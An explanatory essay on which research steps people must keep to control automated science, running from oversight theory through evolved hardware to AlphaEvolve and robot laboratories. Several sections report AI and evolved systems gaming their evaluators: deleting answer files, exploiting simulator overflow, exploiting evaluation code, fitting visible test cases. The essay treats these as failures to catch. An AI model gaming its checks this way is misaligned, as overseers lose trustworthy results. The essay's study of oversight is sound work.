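# Which steps of research people must keep to stay in control of automated science

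## The research loop and the three points where people can control it

Automated science is research in which machines do work that scientists used to do, such as suggesting hypotheses, running experiments, analysing data and writing papers. The ambition is decades old, but *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) found that automation had mostly been limited to tasks whose goals people could specify clearly, like designing an experiment or fitting a statistical model. Newer systems use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write code and operate other software. An *AI scientist* is a system of language-model agents that carries out most or all of a research project. Such systems raise the question of which parts of the work people need to keep to stay in control of it.

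Research goes round in a cycle. Someone chooses a problem, defines success, proposes ideas, tests them, checks the results, and then chooses again in light of what came out. This cycle is the *research loop*. A *control point* is a step of the loop at which a person's decision can change what the whole loop does. There are three:

- *Problem selection* is deciding which question is worth working on.
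- *Objective specification* is stating what counts as success in a form the system can pursue, such as a score, a test or a formal statement.
- *Result verification* is establishing that a reported result is true and means what its authors say it means.

### One turn of the loop: a better battery material

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the search for a solid battery electrolyte as its running example. The electrolyte is the material that ions move through as the battery charges and discharges. In most lithium batteries it is a liquid, and many researchers would like to replace it with a solid.

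The research loop starts before any computer runs, when someone has to judge which problem is holding the field back. With solid electrolytes, the problem may be that ions move through the material too slowly, that it breaks down where it touches the electrodes, or that it is too hard to manufacture in bulk. Software can already generate candidate materials to fit whichever property a chemist names, but Bisht and colleagues point out that it does not work out which property to name.

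Suppose the team picks slow ions. It now needs a target that a machine can work toward, and the obvious one is ionic conductivity, which an instrument can measure. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory where ionic conductivity was a primary objective and language-model agents proposed the experiments. One agent looked for odd samples and designed control experiments to explain them, while others looked for patterns and tried chemical substitutions. Progress was slow at first, and no sample in the first seven batches got above 0.1 millisiemens per centimetre. Simulation can screen far more materials. In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, Chen and Nguyen (2024) started from more than 32 million candidates, predicted that about half a million might be stable,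 and ended with 18 promising ones.

The next step is testing. Bisht and colleagues say that simulating one material takes hours and gives only a proxy for its real stability, while trying to make it can take months. A finished battery also has to be tested for how long it lasts. The lithium cells in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for battery lifetime early prediction* (2022) took between 5 and 80 days of charging and discharging, with an average of 26, to wear down to 80% of their nominal capacity.

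Finally, the team has to decide whether the robot made the intended material, and whether the conductivity reading reflects the material or just the shape of the sample. The answers inform the next choice of problem, and the loop starts again.

Problem selection is easy to confuse with choosing a hypothesis. As a rough test, a decision is problem selection if deciding differently would change the question that the results answer. An agent that swaps one element for another to see whether ions move faster is choosing a hypothesis, and it can do this thousands of times without changing the question that people set. Deciding that manufacturing cost matters more than ion speed does change the question, so it is problem selection.

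### Deciding, approving and letting go

*Delegation* means letting a machine make a decision, whether or not a person formally approves it afterwards. It comes in degrees, and a project can sit at a different degree at each control point:

- A person decides. The machine may offer options, but a person weighs them and picks.
- A person approves. The machine picks, and a person can refuse.
- The machine decides. The loop moves on without waiting for anyone.

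Approvals can involve very different amounts of scrutiny. One chemist might read a proposed experiment and work out what it would show before signing it off, while another clicks through forty proposals in a morning. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, note that nobody can observe whether a researcher "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had already ranked first. They propose that a named person answer for each research question, be able to give reasons for it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal.

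Counting final choices can therefore overstate the human share of the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of an AI system that people developed with the help of agents, reports that humans made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters. But over four weeks of the project, the daily median number of agent actions per human prompt more than doubled, from 11 to 28.5.

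Tools can also influence a choice that people still formally make. Hao and colleagues, cited by Bisht and colleagues, analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics under study shrinks by 4.63%. Bisht and colleagues explain that researchers drift toward problems with plenty of data and a number to optimise because AI works best on them.

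One way to use approval more carefully is to sort decisions by risk. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and judgment calls. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes a narrower use of approval, in which the AI lists every assumption it had to add to the researcher's request and the researcher accepts or rejects each one. Research fields have unwritten rules about units, sampling and significance thresholds, and an automatic checker cannot flag a breach of a rule it lacks.

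### What counts as oversight

*Meaningful oversight* is a person's ability to notice an error, stop or redirect the work, and answer for the result. A person can have the formal right to approve the work and still have very little control over it.

A similar idea appears in the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments backed "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They first argue that a person can be in the loop without having control. For example, someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on lacks the information and options to control anything. They then set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

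Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts changed, the system's behaviour should change to match. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

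Suppose the battery team learns that its best conductor gives off a poisonous gas in damp air, which gives people a strong reason to drop it. A laboratory that keeps making variants of the material because conductivity is still rising fails to track that reason, even if it runs each experiment well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same kind of failure in a self-driving car, which can brake and merge correctly throughout a trip and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

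The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understood what it could do and was in a position to take responsibility for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system. But the pilot also has a duty to check before the flight that the cockpit setup will let them take the right action in an emergency. A pilot who skips that check and then can't take the right action may be responsible for the crash because of the earlier failure. If the designers made a proper check impossible, they may be responsible instead.

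For research, the two conditions come down to three questions that apply to any case:

- Could a person notice an error?
- Could a person stop or redirect the work?
- Could a person answer for the result?

People who have control on paper may not have it in practice, because noticing errors takes skill that fades without use. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation to laboratories. Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor a machine for rare failures lose the skills they need when a failure comes. Young scientists who train in robotic laboratories may never acquire those skills.

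Baum and colleagues argue that approving an agent's actions one at a time defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only broad patterns is too coarse to prevent some harms. They would add oversight before the agent starts, when people write down its rules, its limits and the conditions under which it must call a human, and afterwards, when people inspect the record and revise the rules. In a research loop, much of the oversight would then happen when people set the problem and the objective, and during verification.

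### When the score and the goal come apart

No single number captures everything people want from a battery. Conductivity is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a highly conductive material can still be useless. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) includes this problem in its formal description of research systems. In that description, every candidate result has a true quality, which nobody can compute in practice. The system optimises the score each candidate gets from an *evaluator*, which is the program, instrument or person that scores candidates.

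Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap between the two as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the task, y is the system's answer, r* is the answer's true worth and r̃ is its score. If Δ were the same for every answer to a task, a higher score would always mean a better answer. In practice it varies, and a search for high scores favours the answers that the evaluator overrates. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward hacking* means raising the score by a route that defeats the purpose of the score.

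Stronger search makes the problem worse. The best conductor among twenty ordinary materials has a fair chance of being a decent candidate overall, but the top of a list of twenty million is more likely to contain materials that break down next to lithium or whose simulated conductivity is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in the training of language models. High scores go with real quality early on, but strong optimisation then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score no longer reflects quality. The survey's examples range from padding an answer with features that tend to score well to rewriting the tests, which a laboratory agent could also do if it can edit its own analysis code.

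One defence is a *held-out test*, which people keep from the system while it works and use to check whether a gain is real. The battery team could hold back a stability measurement and leave it out of the score.

### Why checking is often cheaper than finding, and how far to trust a check

Hope for human control rests largely on the fact that checking an answer can take less work than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests can widen the difference by making every later check quick.

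Checking an answer sometimes takes about as much work as producing it, as with the sum of two 900-digit numbers. It can also take much longer. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. In battery research, measuring conductivity is quick compared with testing a claim about battery life, which requires waiting for batteries to wear out.

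Written research is often slow to check too. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter on bad ones. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce but not comparably easy to verify, because a reader still has to extract the claims, evidence and unstated assumptions from the prose. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) hypothesizes that confirming a suspected error takes less work than finding one, because the checker only has to examine one spot instead of searching the whole solution. If so, machines could search for errors and leave experts to confirm them.

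Some checks are also more reliable than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of verification signal by whether a pass means that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

| Rank | Check | Typical use | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
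| 2 | Executable tests | Software | A right output from a wrong mechanism |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Robotic laboratories | Anything the instruments do not measure |
| 4 | Tracing claims to sources | Literature reviews | Whether a real source supports the conclusion |
| 5 | Proxy score or learned verifier | Automated loops without a firmer test | Errors on unfamiliar cases |
| 6 | Human expert judgment | Joint work by people and AI | Faults that the expert cannot see or does not question |
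| 7 | Agreement among agents, system logs | Multi-agent systems | Mistakes that the agents share |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | AI judges of AI work | Errors that the model's biases favour |

Human experts rank sixth because the ranking is based on how independent a check is and how hard it is to influence, and a persuasive system can mislead an expert. According to Ding and colleagues, a human sign-off catches errors only when the person can see the relevant layer of the work, trusts the system to the right degree, and has a recorded standard to meet. For example, someone who reviews only a program's output can easily miss a fault in its code. Missing material makes checking even harder. Most of the systems in the survey release their code, but far fewer release the records a checker would need.

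The ranking applies to individual claims, so claims from the same project can have different ranks. In the battery laboratory, the claim that a sample conducts well rests on a physical measurement, but the explanation that the new element opened wider channels for the ions may rest only on the model's opinion. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-checked claim tends to make an unchecked one beside it seem more credible.

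Even at the top rank, people still have work to do. A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim in a paper, the artefact that the computer runs, and the verdict that comes back. If the proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it may not be the same statement as the one in the paper. When acceptance is the only measure of success, an AI may keep revising its translation until the software accepts it, and may drift away from the original argument. A person still has to compare the translation with the paper.

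### What each control costs

A project needs one choice of problem and one objective, however many results it produces. Verification costs something for every result. Ma makes the point for science as a whole: filtering works only while the cost of checking one piece of work, multiplied by the number of pieces, stays within what the community can manage. Each new checker also pays much of that cost again. For a single project, the human hours come to roughly

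H = P + S + k × c × n

where P is the time for choosing the problem, S the time for specifying the objective, c the hours that one check takes, n the number of results and k the number of people who check each result.

If a project produces 150 results and each takes two hours to check, one checker needs 300 hours, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks. Two independent checkers need 600 hours between them. Suppose the team also spent 40 hours on the problem and 40 on the objective, which is generous for many projects. If a faster system then produces 1,500 results, those 80 hours stay the same, but a single checker needs 3,000 hours.

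Checking a random sample of 15 of the 150 results cuts the work to 30 hours, but if five of the 150 are wrong, the sample will miss all five about 59% of the time. Better tools can lower c instead. A proof assistant checks the logical steps, so people only have to check that the statement matches the claim. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions so that each checker does not have to rebuild it.

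The early decisions need care even though they take little effort. A badly chosen objective can spoil all 150 results, whereas a missed error may spoil only one, or several if later work builds on it. People may also need to revise the objective once the system finds ways around it, so they rarely spend the effort S only once.

### Set the mission or hold the check

Researchers disagree about where to spend limited human attention. Some think people should set the mission. Le Cong, a Stanford professor, told the biotechnology news outlet GEN that the scientist is like the passenger in a self-driving car, who picks the destination and leaves the driving to the machine. Cong thinks scientists should frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results while AI runs the experiments.

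Heidari and Mohseni make the most demanding case for having people choose the research questions, because they assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They argue that values take shape through deliberation, so even a correct prediction of what people would choose cannot replace the choosing, just as a perfect forecast of an election could not replace the vote. They would delegate checking whether results reproduce more than any other phase, provided that researchers understand the work being checked. Musslick and colleagues also tie the choice of a research question to human needs that keep changing. Cost is another reason to leave this choice to people.

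The other camp wants people to keep control of checking results. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* holds that expert review remains essential for establishing that AI results are valid, even as AI widens the range of what science can explore. The structure of the loop gives this view some support, because people choose the next problem based on the last results. If those results are false and nobody can tell, people have only nominal control over that choice. Heidari and Mohseni partly agree. They want a check that does not rely entirely on AI systems as long as nobody can independently confirm that those systems are reliable and pursue human ends.

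People who keep only the mission may receive 150 wrong answers to a good question, while those who keep only the check may certify 150 true answers about conductivity when the real obstacle was manufacturing. Ding and colleagues' ranking further complicates the second position because it favors independence from the system under test, which a proof assistant or an instrument can provide better than a tired expert. Keeping the check might then mean choosing the instrument and understanding its limits, with people reading only a fraction of the results. That option is weakest for *hard-to-supervise tasks*, where human approval is poor evidence that the work is correct and no proof assistant or instrument can settle the matter.

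## Evolved circuits and antennas, where people wrote the goal and tested the result

Long before language models, engineers used *evolutionary algorithms* to produce designs. These programs improve a set of candidate solutions by copying the best ones with small random changes. People chose the problem, wrote down what counted as success and measured the finished product, but they did not work out the design themselves. In one famous case, nobody could fully explain the design afterwards.

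### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose an engineer wants a legged robot to walk, an example that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) use in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Fill a *population* with random candidates, such as 50 random control programs for the robot's legs.
2. Score each candidate with a *fitness function*, such as the distance the robot covers before it falls over.
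3. *Select* parents, giving high scorers a better chance.
4. Copy the parents with small random changes, called *mutations*, and often combine pieces of two parents.
5. Return to step 2 with the new generation, and stop when the scores are good enough or time runs out.

The fitness function defines the objective and evaluates each design against it. Because the mutations are random, only selection by score can move the designs toward what the engineer wants.

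### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran this process on a real chip instead of a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which means software can rearrange its circuitry. The experiment used only a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of those 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours.

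In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) set the task of telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was supposed to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but the circuit had none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' cycles are about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

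A desktop computer loaded each of 50 candidate circuits onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

so a circuit did well if its average output differed strongly between the tones. Getting this score right took some work. In earlier experiments Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1. Those experiments failed, because a useful score had to reward very small improvements. The constants k₁ and k₂ mattered too. Thompson set them so that a circuit that simply passed its input through would score zero. Without that correction, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits some credit and the search got stuck on them.

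The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 3,500 an oscilloscope showed the right behaviour apart from rare stray spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half had any chain of connections through which they could affect the output. A program next froze cells at constant values, keeping each one frozen if the circuit still worked. That left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not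 establish which.

The circuit worked perfectly within about 5°C of 31°C, the temperature range in which it had evolved. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At either extreme, the output flickered for one of the two tones. Moving the best circuit to another region of the same chip reduced its fitness by about 7%, although 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson doubted that the design would work on another chip of the same model, but he did not test this in the 1996 paper. In a later account, Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip.

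Thompson could notice errors and could stop or redirect the work at any time, but nobody could predict how the circuit would behave in untested conditions. The fitness function did not reward coping with heat or with other chips, so there was no reason to expect the circuit to cope with either. Thompson proposed a broader test that would score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This might produce a sturdier circuit without making it any easier to understand. Thompson did not promise success, because no test could cover every combination of conditions.

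### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) was designed to try out new technology on three satellites, each about half a metre across. A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for them when Linden, Hornby and colleagues, a team that included Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center, evolved an alternative. The mission's requirements came as numbers:

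- The gain, which measures how strongly an antenna transmits in a given direction, had to be at least 0 decibels at all angles from 40 to 80 degrees away from straight up.
- The standing wave ratio, which rises above 1 as more of the signal bounces back into the equipment, had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency.
- The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

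Each candidate was a list of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A simulator worked out how the finished shape would perform, and the fitness function multiplied three penalties together:

F = standing wave penalty × gain error × gain outliers

A lower score was better, and the last term in the score counted the directions in which the gain fell below the minimum. Lohn said in an announcement carried by SpaceNews, "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have." The program took about ten hours to produce the first design.

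That antenna was already in flight-qualification tests when the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The satellites now needed a gain of at least −5 decibels at angles closer to straight up. The first antenna had four identical arms, and its symmetry left a dead spot directly overhead, so the engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had proved difficult to build precisely.

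The engineers then rewrote the score. Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they replaced the outlier term with one that rewarded an even signal all the way round. To leave a margin, they aimed for 2 decibels at angles where the mission required only 0. Shortfalls between 40 and 80 degrees counted up to ten times as much as shortfalls nearer the vertical. Changing the software and evolving a new antenna took less than a month.

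The evolved antenna looks like a bent paper clip, a shape that NASA says most human designers would never think of. The engineers built it and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves, where it met the requirements. They also tested antennas in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Two conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each type reached 80%, and two evolved ones reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one. It launched on 22 March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

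The orbit change shows why it matters that people can rewrite an objective. The first antenna would have kept its excellent score, because the old fitness function did not account for the new orbit. Someone had to see that the change mattered and turn it into new numbers for the fitness function. Measuring the built antenna in the chamber was a separate safeguard. The search had used only the simulator, so these measurements would probably have exposed an antenna that scored well because of a simulator error.

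### High scores for the wrong thing

Simulators and fitness functions do contain such errors. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand stories of surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Many describe what people now call reward hacking.

A researcher named Krcah was evolving simulated creatures to jump. Krcah first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some tall creatures now did nearly ten times better, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them move. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air without jumping.

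A second case involved GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. One of its tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once. Researchers inspected the programs and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the test gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing.

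In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the plane and pilot. The problem seemed likely to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulated physics. The evolved software was applying a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a crushing stop as a gentle one.

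Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the inputs random, but some programs still passed by only sometimes doing the tasks that sped up their copying. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population, down each line of descent.

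People caught these failures by watching the behaviour, reading the programs, questioning an easy success or measuring outside the test. A collection like this can't include failures that nobody noticed, so it is poor evidence of how often people catch them. The errors were also large. If Feldt's simulator had made slightly rough landings look slightly smoother, people might have accepted the result as good engineering. Feldt's suspicion depended on a sense of how hard the task should be, and that sense becomes less useful as machines routinely solve hard problems quickly.

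### AlphaEvolve and the search for gaps

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its 2025 successor AlphaEvolve keep the evolutionary loop but replace random mutation with a language model that rewrites computer code. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues compare the two in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands.

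According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch produced one of the first language-model-driven results on open problems. It found record-breaking cap sets, collections of points with no three in a line. The first AlphaEvolve paper also included applications outside mathematics. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling, hardware circuits and the training of language models among them, and notes that the method applies only to fields with an automatic evaluator.

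The user usually supplies the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve can't change it. Georgiev and colleagues applied the system to 67 mathematical problems, typically taking up to a few hours to set each one up. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had also helped with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new results from an open-source system of the same kind.

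Georgiev and colleagues also ran into reward hacking, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators made it possible, for example, by checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. If a function must never be negative, a search can pass such a check with a function that dips below zero between the points. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, wrote in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code, such as overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions.

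*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports how often a detector flagged candidates for evaluation hacks. The task's best human score, 2.6340, matches that of a standard puzzle about packing 26 circles into a 1-by-1 square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The detector flagged 16.6% of candidates in one run and 7.8% in another, but none from a smaller model. With the detector off, the top raw score rose above 10 billion. That score is obviously wrong, because no circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5 and so the total can't exceed 13, but a false score of 2.637 would be much harder to spot.

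### Rewriting the objective, with an AI's help

AI now helps people write even the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians from outside Google who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians described a problem in a chat window, and an AI assistant drafted the starting program and the evaluator. One participant was grateful for this because they couldn't have got anywhere if they had needed to write code.

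Here people delegated specifying the objective but stayed heavily involved. They expected the first draft to be wrong, tried it in a short test run and corrected it. One user deliberately gave little thought to the description because it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and then fix it. Many started with short experiments and changed the setup several times before committing to a run that would last days.

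In one conversation in the study, a user and a member of the AlphaEvolve team worked on a problem about slicing edges with as few flat cuts as possible. The search could reach six cuts but got no signal about whether it was getting closer to five, much as Thompson's early circuits got no credit for small improvements. The two discussed partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The user worried that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, so the team member suggested a high penalty for every edge missed. Decisions like this determine what the search will find, and a mathematician who accepted the assistant's first draft would not have to make them.

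Reward hacks were frequent even though a second AI checked each setup for known loopholes. One evolved program created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Another participant said that often, when a run seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating." The mathematicians found such problems mostly by looking at pictures of the mathematical objects and checking whether the score was rising by more than rounding error. They rarely found them by reading the code, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. After finding a loophole, they closed it and started again, which they could do because they had no strict limits on computing. A team with only enough computing for one long run has fewer chances to find its evaluator's flaws.

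### Hiding the test from the search

Another defence is to hide the evaluator's code from the agents. Ai, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, a November 2026 paper from Huawei. They ran three systems of coding agents on a signal-processing task, with three runs in each condition. In one condition the agents could read the evaluator, including its fixed test cases. In the other they could see the rules but not the code. The researchers then scored the resulting programs on kinds of signals and noise that were not in the evaluator.

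| System | Official score, code hidden | Official score, code visible | New signals, code hidden | New signals, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 | 0.793 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.741 | 0.721 |

When the systems could read the evaluator's code, their official scores rose by 0.093 on average, but their scores on new signals rose by only 0.009. Two of the three systems did worse on new signals. The third, a single CORAL agent, gained 0.066 on them, so reading the code probably helped it understand the task as well as fit the test cases. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only three runs per condition, but all three systems' official scores rose much more than their performance on new signals did. Someone who saw only the official scores would have concluded that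 access to the code led the systems to write much better programs.

Visibility changed the score by less than 1% on the circle-packing task, where the evaluator scores the one arrangement that people want and there is no sample of test cases to memorise.

### Where a test can replace understanding

The circle-packing result suggests that people can do without understanding a design if the test covers everything the product will have to do. Whether a packing of 26 circles is valid doesn't depend on anyone knowing how the program found it. The antenna comes close to meeting this condition, because engineers knew which angles and frequencies it would use and could test it at those. Thompson's circuit is much further from meeting it. In a real product, such a circuit would be exposed to temperatures, voltages and neighbouring components that no one had tested, and its designers would have no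 theory for predicting which ones could make it fail.

As Thompson explains, engineers normally divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out in advance what the whole would do. Evolution doesn't need these restrictions, which helps explain how the circuit worked with so few cells. Engineers can surround a strange component with simpler circuitry that resets it after a failure, but only if they know what a failure looks like.

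Mathematicians want an explanation as well as a valid answer, because the explanation can lead to the next result. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, stresses that AlphaEvolve explored constructions in that work and did not prove theorems. The mathematician still had to design a score that reflected the intended mathematics, interpret the output and supply the proofs.

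Georgiev and colleagues could choose between two modes of AlphaEvolve, depending on how much explanation they wanted. In search mode, it evolves programs that look for a good object, and these programs are hard to interpret even when the object is easy to check. In generalizer mode, it must write one program that works for problems of many sizes, which favours patterns people can study. This mode produced new Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system derived a proof and a third translated it into a form that the proof assistant Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

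AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction for Nikodym sets, a related type of set. The construction used complicated surfaces, and AlphaEvolve's companion AI had difficulty analysing it. The mathematicians replaced these surfaces with simpler ones, added ideas from probability and obtained a better result than AlphaEvolve's. A team that relied only on the score would have accepted the original construction and missed the improvement.

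People also set better goals when they understand what they are working on. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem. In one experiment, just telling it that a better construction was possible led it to find one. Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use may therefore apply to writing objectives as well as to spotting errors.

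## Two robot laboratories, Adam and the A-Lab

A measuring chamber can show whether an antenna meets its required gain, but a robot laboratory has to reach conclusions about nature, such as what a gene does or what a powder consists of, often from indirect evidence. Adam, which studied yeast in the 2000s, and the A-Lab, which made inorganic powders in the 2020s, both ran experiments and interpreted the results with little human help. When people checked the conclusions, Adam's mostly held up, but outside chemists disputed nearly all of the A-Lab's.

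### Adam and the orphan enzymes

Adam was a collection of freezers, incubators and robot arms at Aberystwyth University in Wales, run by software that planned its own experiments. Ross King led the team that built it.

The team gave Adam a problem about baker's yeast. Most chemical reactions in a yeast cell need an *enzyme*, a protein that speeds the reaction up. For some of these enzymes, called *orphan enzymes*, nobody knew which gene held the instructions for making them.

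People also supplied most of Adam's background knowledge. They wrote a logical model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 *metabolites*, the small molecules that metabolic reactions use and produce. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped build the model and designed the basic experimental format, including the growth conditions.

The *Supporting Online Material* that Adam's builders published explains how the software formed hypotheses:

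1. Find a reaction in the model with no known gene.
2. Work out whether yeast would grow differently without that reaction.
3. Look up genes from other organisms that make the same class of enzyme.
4. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
5. Propose that each close match makes the orphan enzyme.

This works because related genes in different species often keep the function their common ancestor had. Adam's database held one gene for an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, and that gene came from the rat. Three yeast genes resembled it, so Adam produced three hypotheses.

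To test a hypothesis, Adam compared ordinary yeast with a strain that lacked the gene. It used the model to pick metabolites within two reactions of the orphan enzyme, then grew both strains with and without each one. If the gene codes for the enzyme, the extra metabolite should affect the two strains differently. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, so Adam had to detect small differences. It grew 24 copies of each combination of strain and growth medium, arranged so that local conditions on the plate would not favour one combination. It could start more than 1,000 experiments a day and measured the density of each culture at least every half hour.

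Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. For 18 of them, the growth difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If all 20 had been wrong, chance would have produced about one such result. The team counted 12 of the 18 as confirmed hypotheses that had no previous evidence.

### How people checked Adam

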